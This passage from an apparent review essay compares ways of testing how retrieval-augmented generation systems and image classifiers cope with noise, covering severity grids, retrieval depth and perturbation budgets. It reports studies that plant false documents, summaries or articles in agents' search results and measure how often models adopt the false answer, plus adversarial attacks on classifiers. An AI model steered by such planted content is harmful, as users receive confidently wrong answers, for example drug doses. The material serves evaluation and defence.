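| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
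| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The models were almost equal with clean documents, where Qwen3-32B answered all 700 questions correctly and Opus missed two. With factual corruption, Qwen scored 45 points lower than Opus. Qwen's lead on clean documents is so small that factual corruption in about one question out of 150 would cancel it. Qwen also knew more without documents, beating Opus by 4.5 points with no retrieval, but this did not protect it from factual corruption.

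The types of noise can't be placed on a common scale of harm because their relative effects differ too much between models. Contradictions lowered Sonnet's score by 48 points, slightly more than factual corruption did, but they lowered Opus's score by only about 10 points, less than half the drop from factual corruption.

The two mild types of noise, relevance poisoning and numeric typos, are milder than their names suggest. Llama scored 42.3% without documents and 94.0% with relevance poisoning, which is possible only because the poisoned documents were gold documents with padding and still contained the answer. The test therefore does not show how models handle documents that are merely useless. The numeric typos kept the correct letter, and the scoring looked only at the letter, so an answer that gave a drug dose as 10 mg instead of 100 mg would still count as correct if its letter was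 right.

### When the middle level is the worst

These are the scores for contradictions at each level.

| Severity | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 55.7 | 89.1 | 67.1 | 44.9 | 38.0 |
| Moderate | 41.1 | 88.4 | 59.7 | 35.7 | 23.1 |
| Obvious | 56.1 | 90.1 | 68.1 | 45.6 | 33.9 |

Someone who tested only subtle and obvious contradictions would conclude that severity hardly mattered for most of these models. They would estimate Sonnet's moderate score at about 56%, 15 points too high. Yang and colleagues warn that chance could explain some of the dips at moderate severity, but in their figures the smallest of the four clear dips, DeepSeek R1's, is 7.4 points, against a margin of error of about ±5.0. Only Opus's dip is too small to be considered clear.

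The reason for the dip is less clear. Moderately confident contradictions may be the most persuasive because hedged ones are easy to dismiss and blunt ones are conspicuous. But Haiku wrote all the documents and no human readers checked the severity labels, so the instructions it was given for "moderate" may simply have produced more convincing text. All five models read the same documents, so their agreement is evidence that these particular contradictions were more misleading, but not that moderate ones generally are. If the labels have no reliable order, the three scores are results from separate tests and don't show a trend across severity. Either way, a tester could not have known in advance which level would be the worst.

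Severity made little difference within the other types. With factual corruption, no model's score varied by more than three points across severity levels. The paper reports a gap of four points or less between subtle and obvious noise within every type, but Llama scored 96.3% with subtle filler and 89.1% with obvious filler.

Using Haiku as the only generator raises another doubt, because two of the five tested models, Sonnet and Opus, are also from Anthropic and may be familiar with its style. That familiarity cannot fully explain Opus's lead, since Sonnet lost 47 points to factual corruption. The models also reached the retriever through different interfaces, but Sonnet and Opus used the same kind, so the 22-point gap between them under factual corruption is a cleaner comparison than the larger gap between Opus and Qwen.

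### Mixing the kinds together

When the retriever could return any version of a document, about 79% of the documents it returned were corrupted. All the models scored far higher on this mixture than with factual corruption alone. Only DeepSeek R1 and Sonnet changed places between the two conditions, though Yang and colleagues write that treating the conditions as equivalent "reverses system rankings". DeepSeek R1 led Sonnet by 8.9 points on the mixture and trailed it by 1.8 points under factual corruption, but the 1.8-point gap is within the margin of error. The models ranked in the same order under contradictions as on the mixture.

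The gaps between models changed much more than their order. Qwen was within a point of Sonnet on the mixture but 22 points behind under factual corruption. The two would seem equivalent to a company that compared only their mixed scores, but Qwen would be the worse choice if the company's documents were mostly out of date.

Ten of the thirteen versions of each article still contain the correct answer, and only the three factual corruptions lack it. The 79% is therefore not a noise ratio in the usual sense, and the mixture is much richer in evidence than a Magic Mushroom prompt with 80% noise.

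Scores for separate types of noise can also understate how well a system copes with a mixture. If each answer depended on one document, drawn from a mix of 21% clean documents and equal shares of the four corruptions, the weighted average of the separate scores would be 73.0% for Qwen and 82.1% for DeepSeek R1. They actually scored 81.6% and 91.3%, and all five models beat this prediction by three to nine points. Models are probably less likely to give a wrong answer found in one document when another document in the prompt gives the right one.

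### How false, and on whose authority

Severity can also be measured in real units, such as years. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions, each with one document whose answer they had altered. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures from the news by factors between 0.1 and 10, and shifted years by up to a century. They also replaced names with increasingly silly ones, changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, for example.

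The models adopted a false value less often the further it was from the truth, so small errors reduced accuracy more than large ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which the source document gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, 45 mg when the document stated that value, and 20 mg again when the document stated 300 mg.

This differs from RAGStress, where plausible and implausible wrong options did about equal harm. Perhaps even a poor exam option is more believable than a tenfold overdose. *ClashEval* also shows why accuracy is an incomplete measure of harm, since a dose 1.5 times too high and one ten times too high each count as one wrong answer, although the consequences for a patient could be very different.

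As in RAGStress, good performance with correct documents did not predict resistance to false ones. Claude Opus (the 2024 version) and GPT-4o both followed the document about 90% of the time when it was right and their own answer was wrong. When the document was wrong and their own answer was right, Opus followed the document in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 61%.

Wu and colleagues also ran one small experiment on how the amount and kind of text interact, and found that adding documents can help or hurt depending on whether the main one is true. When they added four related documents to the altered document, GPT-4o's adoption of false answers fell from 58% to 38%. The same addition to a correct document lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%.

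A false document can also do more harm when it appears more authoritative, but only up to a point. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents, which are models that run their own searches, by planting one false summary in a document collection. GPT-5.4 was given the same false claim in three forms. Of the 81 tasks it had solved without the summary, it switched to the false answer on 54% when the source was a hedged forum post, 84% when it was a trade review and 83% when it was an official audit report. A tester who compared only the review and the audit report would have concluded that the source did not matter.

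### Errors in the question

Noise can also come from the user's question. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests questions with typing errors in 10% or 25% of their words, and questions that GPT-4o reworded to be more formal, more ambiguous or more long-winded. One rewording turned an eight-word question about the date of the Cannes film festival into a 42-word sentence with remarks on the city and the guests.

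The table shows the percentage of relevant documents that reached the top five. BGE retrieves documents by comparing vectors, while BM25 scores them by the words they share with the question. Natural Questions uses Wikipedia, and BioASQ uses biomedical articles.

| Questions and retriever | Original | 10% typos | 25% typos | Long-winded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BGE | 64.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 55.1 |
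| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 23.6 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 33.0 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 25.0 |

Retrieval got worse with more typos in every row, as expected, but varying the typo rate doesn't show how other kinds of error affect retrieval. On BioASQ, BM25 found more than BGE on the original questions and at both typo levels, yet BGE led by eight points on the long-winded questions, probably because the extra words gave BM25 many accidental matches. Testing only typos, even at many more rates, would have favoured BM25 throughout.

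Some of this noise raises the noise ratio. A misspelt question retrieves fewer relevant documents, and when Perçin and colleagues gave the generators gold documents instead, the generators mostly recovered from typos at the 10% level. But long-winded biomedical questions caused large losses even with gold documents, so poor retrieval was not the only cause.

Not every test with several error rates is a sweep of severity. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, created versions of six question sets with error rates of 20% and 40%, but these are the shares of questions that contain errors. The errors themselves are equally severe in both versions. If a system scores A on clean questions and B on corrupted ones, its expected score at rate r is

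(1 − r) · A + r · B

This is a straight line for any system. A tester could calculate the 40% result from the clean and 20% versions, so running the 40% version only helps reduce sampling error.

### Do stronger models make the problem disappear?

Detailed noise tests will not be worth running if future models ignore noise of every kind. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this possibility. It compares ways of training a generator to cope with imperfect documents, such as training on gold documents or on random ones from the retriever's results. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the best of four methods beat the worst by 14.65% with Llama-2 7B but by only 4.36% with the newer Llama-3 8B. The paper concludes that complex robustness training matters less as models improve.

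The trend is weaker than it appears from those two figures. Across all eight training methods in the main comparison, the gap on TriviaQA narrowed only from 14.7% to 11.7%. The gap also did not shrink steadily with model size. On HotpotQA, four methods came within 0.1 points of each other for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but only within 0.8 points for the 72-billion-parameter version.

Ding and colleagues also tested only ordinary noise, using the top five Wikipedia passages from a standard retriever and planting no false documents. A model may no longer need special training to ignore useless passages, but it may still believe false ones.

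The RAGStress results fit that distinction. Relevance poisoning lowered the score of every model except Llama by about a point or less. Under factual corruption, Qwen3-32B scored less than three points above Llama 3.1 8B, a model a quarter of its size. Opus, the newest of the five, lost the fewest points on all four types of noise, so progress does help, but it still lost 25 points under factual corruption.

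Tests of agents found larger losses in strong models. Each task in *DRNOISE* includes two sets of records from which an agent can work out the right answer, and a planted summary that states a wrong one. The summary cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 96.3% to 26.0%, GPT-5.4's from 81.7% to 15.7% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%. GPT-5.4 could evaluate the evidence when it had all of it, answering 91 of 100 tasks correctly when given every record along with the false summary. When it had to search for itself, the summary reduced its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, a problem that better reading alone would not fix.

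*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) placed one false article at the top of an agent's search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the older GPT-4o's fell from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 lost twice as many points but kept a larger fraction of its original accuracy, so whether the stronger model looks more robust depends on the measure. A small group of people did the same task, and their accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%.

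False claims in the question can also reveal differences between strong models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that four leading models scored within 8 points of each other on ordinary news questions but differed by up to 51 points when the questions contained false premises.

These experiments test only one amount of false information, but that is enough to show that a model can be highly accurate on clean input and still be misled by false information. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

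### What a grid adds and what it costs

A sweep of the noise ratio with a fixed mix of documents cannot show what would happen with a different mix. A grid of type by severity lets testers extend the weighted sum from earlier to

reliability = Σ R(t, s) · p(t, s)

with R and p now depending on the type t and severity s of the noise. The mixed results in RAGStress are a warning that this is only an approximation when several kinds arrive in the same prompt.

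The RAGStress grid never varies the share of corrupted documents within a noise type. Magic Mushroom varies the share but has no severity levels. A company therefore can't use either test to find out whether one moderate contradiction among five documents is worse than three obvious ones.

Filling that gap would take a lot of work. The twelve corrupted conditions require 8,400 answers per model, compared with 2,100 for three levels of a single noise type. Testing each of the twelve with one to five corrupted documents out of five, plus one clean condition, would require 61 conditions and 42,700 answers per model. Human readers might also have to confirm the severity labels.

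A tester could run fewer conditions by starting with one level of each noise type and adding levels only for the harmful types. In RAGStress, a tester could have started with the four moderate conditions and then added the subtle and obvious versions of factual corruption and contradiction, for a total of eight conditions instead of twelve. This would have found the dip in the contradiction results but missed the seven or eight points that Llama lost with the most off-topic filler.

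## Tests with the documents that real retrievers return

Testing combinations of noise types and severities is worthwhile only if the noise resembles the documents a retriever returns for users' questions. In Magic Mushroom and RAGStress, language models wrote the false documents, and the researchers chose which kinds of noise a prompt could contain. One objection is that no retriever behaves this way, so testers should run a real one instead.

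### The case against artificial noise

A system that searches Wikipedia or established news outlets rarely retrieves a passage in which someone has replaced the right name with a wrong one. Most of its noise is true but irrelevant. In Magic Mushroom, the sharp decline began at about 90% noise instead of 50% when Zhang and colleagues left out the false documents, so a company that searches credible sources could worry needlessly about the 50% threshold.

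The proportions of noise are artificial too. Perçin and colleagues explain that each question has only a limited number of relevant documents, so raising k, the number of documents retrieved, increases the share of irrelevant ones. If the collection holds g relevant passages, the noise ratio cannot be lower than 1 − g/k. For a question with one relevant passage, the minimum is 80% at k = 5 and 90% at k = 10, and no value of k gives 30%. Many pages may repeat a popular fact, which lowers the minimum, but few retrievers will find the ten rewordings of one passage that make up a clean prompt in Magic Mushroom.

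This matters for the choice between Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama-3.1 70B. Suppose that every question has one relevant passage and that the retriever includes it among ten documents for a share h of questions. The noise level is then 90% when the passage is retrieved and 100% when it is not. Qwen would score 52.2h + 14.2(1 − h) and Llama 58.8h + 28.9(1 − h), so Llama would score higher for any value of h. Qwen's lead at 50% and 70% noise would not matter, because those levels would never occur.

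But the calculation used scores from an artificial sweep and could not have been done with a single test at 50% noise. The objection is a good reason not to treat every noise level as equally likely or trust a curve measured with the wrong kind of noise, but it is a weaker reason to give up sweeps altogether. Not everyone can count on credible sources either, since a company's own files may include outdated price lists and policies.

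### Three requirements that need no artificial noise

Researchers who favour real retrieval have proposed three requirements for a robust system. Its answers should be at least as good with retrieved documents as without them, extra documents should not make the answers worse, and the order of the documents should not matter. To check this, a tester varies how many documents a real retriever returns and changes their order.

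Let f(q, k, o) be the score on question q with k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) the score without documents. In their simplest form, the three measures are

- no-degradation rate = share of all (q, k, o) for which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0)
- retrieval size robustness = share of all (q, k, o) for which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) at every smaller depth j tested
- retrieval order robustness = share of all (q, k) for which f(q, k, o) is the same in every order o

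For example, a generator might answer a question correctly with no documents and with five, wrongly with ten, and correctly with 25. It would meet the first requirement at two of the three depths. It would meet the second at 25 documents but not at ten, and so score one out of two, because the smallest depth has no smaller one to be compared with.

These measures compare results question by question, so they detect damage that doesn't show up in an average. A generator that gains 50 correct answers from retrieval and loses 50 others has the same accuracy as before, but the users who receive the 50 new errors are worse off.

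A generator that ignores its documents scores 100% on all three measures, and so does one that is always wrong. The no-degradation rate also favors generators that answer fewer questions correctly without documents, because a wrong answer cannot get worse. Two generators with the same rate may therefore differ in how often documents turn their correct answers into wrong ones. Calculating the rate only over questions answered correctly without documents would fix that. Accuracy should be reported with all three measures.

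### Why depth is a natural stress, and what it mixes together

Every RAG engineer already has to choose one noise setting, which is depth, the number k of documents retrieved. Raising k makes the prompt noisier without anyone having to write false documents, and the added noise is what the retriever would return in use. Testing at several depths therefore measures performance across noise levels and directly helps the engineer choose k.

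But greater depth brings evidence as well as noise. Let h(k) be the share of questions whose needed passage is among the top k, a(k) the accuracy on those questions, and b(k) the accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy(k) = h(k) · a(k) + (1 − h(k)) · b(k)

The figures below are invented, but they show how the two effects can cancel.

| | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed passage retrieved | 65% | 80% |
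| Accuracy when it is there | 80% | 72% |
| Accuracy when it is missing | 20% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 59.0% | 60.6% |

The extra evidence adds about 8.6 points here, and the extra noise subtracts about 7.0. An engineer who saw only the bottom row would think that the generator handled fifteen more documents well, although it became markedly worse at using the evidence it was given.

Suppose the same generator is paired with a better retriever, which finds the passage for 90% of questions at k = 5 and 92% at k = 20. Overall accuracy then falls from 74.0% at k = 5 to 67.4% at k = 20. The generator is no more sensitive to noise than before, but the extra documents supply the passage for only another 2% of questions, too few to offset the added noise. A drop in accuracy at greater depth can therefore mean either that the generator is fragile or that the retriever already finds most passages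 at low k.

The effect of retrieving more documents varies across published tests. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested RAG on private scientific collections and found that results were best with three passages for materials science and five for adjuvants, and declined with more. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) compared 1, 5, 10 and 15 documents on four sets of chemistry tasks. Scores rose and then fell on two of them. On Mol-Instructions they kept rising, though by only 1.29 points between five documents and 15, and on SciBench-Chem they fell before they rose. The paper recommends k = 5 for most cases. That is sensible for someone who must pick one value, but it is a poor basis for a claim about robustness, because testing only k = 1 and k = 5 would miss the declines and the recovery at higher values.

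### Generators that level off and generators that decline

Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *RAGGED*, ran the largest comparison of this sort among the studies here. They gave eight generators between one and 50 retrieved passages, using questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, and scored the answers by F1, the word-overlap measure. The two retrievers were BM25 and ColBERT, which compares vectors.

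With ColBERT, the generators fell into two groups. GPT-3.5 and two FLAN models from Google improved up to ten passages or more and then levelled off, except that the FLAN models peaked at a single passage on the biomedical questions. Four Llama models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku peaked before five passages and then declined steadily. The Llama models did better with documents than without them only up to about five passages, and Claude Haiku always did worse with them.

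The models' ranking also changed with the number of retrieved documents, k. Llama 3 scored higher than Llama 2 when neither had documents, but it fell behind as k increased. This happened with real retrieval, without planted documents or an artificial noise ratio, so the unstable rankings in Magic Mushroom and RAGStress are not merely a product of their synthetic noise.

To separate evidence from noise, Hsia and colleagues took the questions for which the retriever had found a gold passage and compared the answers from all k passages with the answers from the gold passages alone. On Natural Questions, Claude Haiku's score with all the passages fell below its no-document score by k = 5, even though the evidence was in the prompt. On BioASQ, removing the noise made much less difference. Better retrieval does not explain the smaller gap, because ColBERT did worse on BioASQ than on Natural Questions.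 Hsia and colleagues suggest that technical vocabulary helps a generator tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

Comparing the two prompts at the same depth is fair because the questions are identical. Comparing across depths is less reliable because the group of questions with a gold passage changes. At k = 50, it includes many questions whose gold passage ranked 30th or 40th, and these are probably harder. Some of the decline along the curve may therefore come from the change of questions rather than from the extra passages.

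The models' input limits and the scoring could also have shaped the groups. The FLAN models accepted only about 2,000 tokens, so once the passages filled that space, a larger k could not affect them and their curves had to level off. GPT-3.5 accepted 16,000 tokens and levelled off too, so the input limit is not the whole explanation. The scoring penalises extra words. If the reference answer is "Rikrok" and a generator writes "Shaggy sings it with Rikrok", the answer is right but its F1 is only 0.33. Mazuryk and colleagues found in their replication that random documents made Llama 3 wordier. If retrieved passages have the same effect, part of the decline in the second group comes from wordier answers rather than more wrong ones.

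The conference version of *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a generator's robustness to noise mainly determines whether RAG is stable and scalable. The paper introduces one score for stability, meaning that performance holds up when k moves away from its best value, and another for scalability, meaning that the generator keeps benefiting as k increases. Separate scores are useful because a generator whose performance is flat from one passage to 50 is stable but gains nothing from the extra passages, while one that climbs to a sharp peak at 20 scales well up to that point but does worse at 30. Like a slope, neither score measures how accurate the generator is.

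The conference version also reports that retrievers, rerankers (programs that re-sort the retrieved documents) and prompts affect performance without fundamentally changing these trends. In the replication of *The Power of Noise*, however, the prompt and the output limit reversed the apparent effect of noise. The replication added random documents to a guaranteed gold one, whereas RAGGED used retrieved passages, and the choice of prompt may well matter less when answers are not cut off after 15 tokens. Still, a depth curve measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

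A better retriever did not always produce better answers. In the 2024 version, ColBERT found far more of the relevant Wikipedia passages than BM25, but this advantage carried over to the answers only for single-hop questions. On biomedical questions, ColBERT had a minimal advantage in retrieval but a larger one in the answers. Noise alone would therefore have been a poor predictor of answer accuracy.

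### Altered documents and retrieved documents on the same questions

If the realism objection is right, results from artificial noise will not match results from real retrieval. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, tested the same generators with both kinds of input, so their figures can be used to check this. Software generated 48,322 questions from company filings, economic surveys by the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and reports on American housing programmes. The experiments used 6,000 of these questions, half single-hop and half multi-hop.

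They altered the questions by changing characters, words or grammar, or by adding irrelevant information. They also altered the gold documents by deleting the answer or by translating the text into another language and back, which changes the wording but keeps the answer. For the real-retrieval measure, they left the question unchanged and gave the generator the top three chunks from each of three retrieval models in turn.

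If the generator can answer a question without documents, it must still answer correctly whatever the documents contain. Otherwise, it must answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and reply "no such info" when they do not. The score is the share of cases in which it meets these requirements.

| Generator | Altered gold documents | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.506 | 0.542 |
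| Qwen3-14B | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.490 | 0.583 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.469 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.446 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.438 | 0.576 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.363 | 0.567 |

Llama-3.1 70B ranks first with altered documents but seventh with retrieved ones. GPT-4.1-nano ranks last with altered documents but beats Llama-3.1 70B with retrieved ones. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Someone choosing a generator for a real retriever would therefore learn little from the results with altered documents.

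This is good evidence for the objection, but only for one kind of artificial test. A prompt with an altered gold document contains no competing passages, while a real retriever returns three chunks of about 600 tokens each, some of them distractors. A sweep that mixes gold documents with distractors would be closer to the real retrieval in the second column, but RARE does not include one.

Zeng and colleagues describe document robustness as the weakest point regardless of the generator's size or design. Their scores show two exceptions, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, which both did worse with retrieved documents. Zeng and colleagues do not explain GPT-4.1-mini's low score, which is odd because the smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 22 points higher. Refusals may have lowered it. Under the prompt, the generator must answer strictly from the documents and reply "no such info" if they are unrelated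 to the question, but the scoring counts that reply as a failure whenever the generator could have answered from memory, so following the prompt can lower the score. Such cases should be fairly rare because the questions are about recent filings, so refusals can only be part of the explanation.

A generator can also earn full credit by refusing to answer when the retriever fails, so the scores are not accuracies. This is why Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher with retrieved documents (0.583) than with altered questions and guaranteed gold documents (0.575).

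Robustness was lower on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones in most domains and under most alterations, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Some gap is unavoidable with real retrieval, because the retriever has to place every needed chunk in the top three. Real retrieval alone could not show whether the retriever or the generator caused the gap. The tests with altered questions help separate the two because they supply the gold documents.

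### How noise varies between users' questions

The argument for testing over a range depends on p, the noise distribution. None of the studies discussed here measures p for a deployed system, which would mean counting how many users' questions arrive at each noise level. They provide averages, and methods that could be adapted to measure p.

For questions with one relevant passage, the retriever's hit rate gives a rough distribution of noise levels. Perçin and colleagues measured a hit rate of 64.6% for BGE's top five passages on Natural Questions. If each question has one relevant passage, about 65% of questions would have 80% noise in their retrieved passages and the other 35% would have 100%, which is far from an even spread between 0% and 100%. With typing errors in a quarter of the words, the two shares would nearly swap. The true noise is probably lower, because passages that nobody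 labelled as relevant may also contain the answer.

When a question needs two passages, an average hit rate is not enough to show how many answers a retriever can support. A retriever that finds half of the needed passages might find one of the two for every question, which supports no answers if each answer requires both. It might instead find both passages for half the questions and neither for the rest, which supports half of the answers.

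Deployed systems can also be much noisier than any test with ten documents. In *Retrieval Performance and Scalability Evaluation*, the software vendor Unique reports that its system retrieved an average of 429 different chunks on a human-resources dataset, 502 on a legal one and 328 on one for due diligence. The system passes all of these chunks to the language model. If five of 429 chunks were relevant, the noise ratio would be 98.8%, and if ten were relevant, it would be 97.7%. Doubling the number of relevant chunks changes the ratio by only about one percentage point, so that number is a better scale than the noise ratio for a system like this. The documentation gives only averages and doesn't show how much the numbers vary between questions.

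*Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) suggests how a company could collect the missing data. It grades passages for usefulness on a scale that goes up to 5 and measures how much of the available high-grade evidence the retriever finds. For generators that are easily distracted, it adds a separate harm rate. A company that kept these grades for each question, instead of averaging them, would have an estimate of p that covers both the kind and the amount of noise.

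### Using both designs

A test with real retrieval estimates the tested system's accuracy better than a test with planted documents. But when accuracy changes, it cannot separate the effect of lost evidence from that of added noise, and it includes few rare cases. If retrieval returns a false document for 1% of questions, a test of 1,500 ordinary questions includes about 15 such cases, and the accuracy measured on them has a margin of error of about ±25 points. Planting false documents for 500 questions reduces the margin to ±4.4 points. However, a test with planted documents cannot measure how often real retrieval returns false ones, and without that figure its result cannot predict accuracy for users.

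A tester can combine the two by running the real retriever on a sample of users' questions and labelling the passages it returns. Labelling ten passages for each of 300 questions takes 3,000 judgements, and the tester may need a larger sample if the decision is close. If the retriever returned only noise for 15% of the 300 questions, the margin of error would be about ±4 points. That range includes 14%, the share at which Qwen and Llama tied when the remaining questions had perfect retrieval. If the share were 25%, Llama would clearly be the better choice.

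The tester then builds the sweep from the retriever's own output. The distractors are passages the retriever returned for the same question, kept in its ranked order, and the tester removes gold passages or adds lower-ranked passages to reach each noise level. Hsia and colleagues did something similar when they removed all the noise from the retrieved set. The tester adds false or outdated documents separately, in the forms found in the labelled sample, and includes extra questions for forms that are rare but harmful.

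The tester can weight the sweep's scores by the labelled shares to get a predicted accuracy, then compare it with the accuracy of the whole system on a fresh sample of questions. Suppose the prediction is 72% and the system gets 64% of 1,000 questions right, with a margin of about ±3 points. The sweep is missing something, perhaps a kind of noise nobody labelled or the link between hard questions and bad retrieval. The tester should look for it before using the curve to predict accuracy with a new retriever. If the two figures agree, that supports the curve, but only for the company's current noise distribution.

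## Image classifiers: fixed perturbation budgets and full curves

Researchers who test image classifiers have argued about fixed stress levels since at least 2019. Their best-known benchmark uses one level per leaderboard, and its critics want full curves across levels instead. Image researchers have also compared artificial stress with real photographs on a larger scale than RAG researchers have so far.

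### The smallest change that fools a classifier

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier give the wrong label. A person may not notice the change. A test has to limit the size of the change, and this limit is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon).

What counts as "large" depends on the measure of distance, called a norm. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, stores each picture as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Perturbation budgets here use these numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any one number, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets every stored number change by up to 8. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, an attacker can change a single stored number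 by 127 or all 3,072 by about 2 each.

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change of size ε or less. Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel input x, with d(x) = 0 if it is already wrong. The robustness curve is then

R(ε) = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

Suppose five images have breaking points of d = 0, 1, 3, 3 and 10, in steps of 1/255. Robust accuracy is 80% on unchanged images, 60% at ε = 2/255, and 20% at both 4/255 and 8/255. Because each image has a breaking point, the stress-strength model applies in its original form, with d as the strength and ε as the stress.

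Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a score at one budget is a guaranteed minimum for every smaller budget.

Finding d(x) exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so testers run attacks, which are programs that search for a successful change. An attack can miss a change that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed plotting the whole robustness curve instead of reporting one point on it. The paper also showed that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve for a linear classifier, but can change the curve's shape when the decision boundary is curved. In one example, every data point lies at the same ℓ₂ distance from the boundary, so all of them fail at the same perturbation size under ℓ₂, but they fail at different sizes under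 ℓ∞.

### Five training methods at three budgets

A year later, Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences. Twelve gave results for only one perturbation budget, five for a few, and five for a wide range. To show why the range matters, they compared five small networks, each trained by a different method, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of test images each network misclassified under ℓ∞ attacks.

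| Budget ε | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin and adversarial training | Margin for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60 | 38 | 43 | 42 | 54 |
| 4/255 | 99 | 68 | 57 | 63 | 74 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 92 | 73 | 84 | 91 |

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, is the best method at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and the worst of the four defences at 8/255. It leads the robust-loss method by five points at the smallest budget and trails it by 19 at the largest. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error on these differences is under 1.5 points, so chance does not explain the reversal. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use.

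Developers also choose a budget to train for, and the resulting network may fail just above it. For example, a method that trains a network to resist changes of up to 0.1 can reach a low error at 0.1 by moving the decision boundary to a distance of 0.101 from each image. A change of 0.11 would then still fool the network, so the error curve would stay low up to 0.1 and climb steeply after it. Risse and colleagues found a change of slope at about 0.1 in two networks trained for that budget, one on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing, and they call it a possible sign of overfitting to the tested threshold. The bend alone does not prove that anything is wrong, since a network that resists every change that matters could have one too. But a test at 0.1 could not have revealed the bend, and the networks' users may also care about larger changes.

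*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares networks trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. It reports that robustness does not transfer from one budget to another, although the network trained at 0.2 remained substantially robust at higher budgets.

### The case for one standard budget

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) deliberately chose fixed budgets for *RobustBench*. Its public leaderboards rank defences at budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ₂) on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

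Croce and colleagues adopted perturbation budgets from earlier research that are small enough to leave the true label unchanged. If a change is large enough to turn a cat into a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" has made no mistake. They also wanted to test models against the kind of attack the models were trained to resist, and they cite criticism that an earlier benchmark ignored this and used excessively large changes.

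They were even more concerned about weak attacks. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, the benchmark's standard set of attacks, cut this to 18.5%, and running one of those attacks repeatedly cut it to 7.4%. That 45-point error is larger than any gap between defences in Risse and colleagues' table. Similarly, in the RAG replication of *The Power of Noise*, faults in the prompt and the scoring affected the results more than the noise did. A curve drawn with a weak attack would have been wrong at every budget, so it makes sense to use computing time on strong attacks first.

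The argument about labels gives only limited support for a single budget, because it sets a ceiling for ε and labels are just as safe at every smaller budget. The ceiling also depends on the images. Risse and colleagues measured how close images of different classes come to each other, and found two German traffic signs only 0.07 apart under ℓ∞. The image halfway between them is within 0.035 of both, so no classifier can be robust on both signs once ε reaches about 9/255. For the closest pair in CIFAR-10, the limit is about 34/255. A budget of 8/255 is therefore close to the maximum for the traffic signs but less than a quarter of the maximum for CIFAR-10.

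Testing models at their training budget is fair to their developers, who should not be penalized for failing at something they never attempted. It also tells developers in advance which point on the curve will be scored. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that papers on attacks have used incompatible measures of success, such as the success rate at one budget or the median size of a successful change. Papers could solve this by all using the same budget or by all reporting the full curve, from which readers could take either figure.

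Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

### Thirty defences over the whole range

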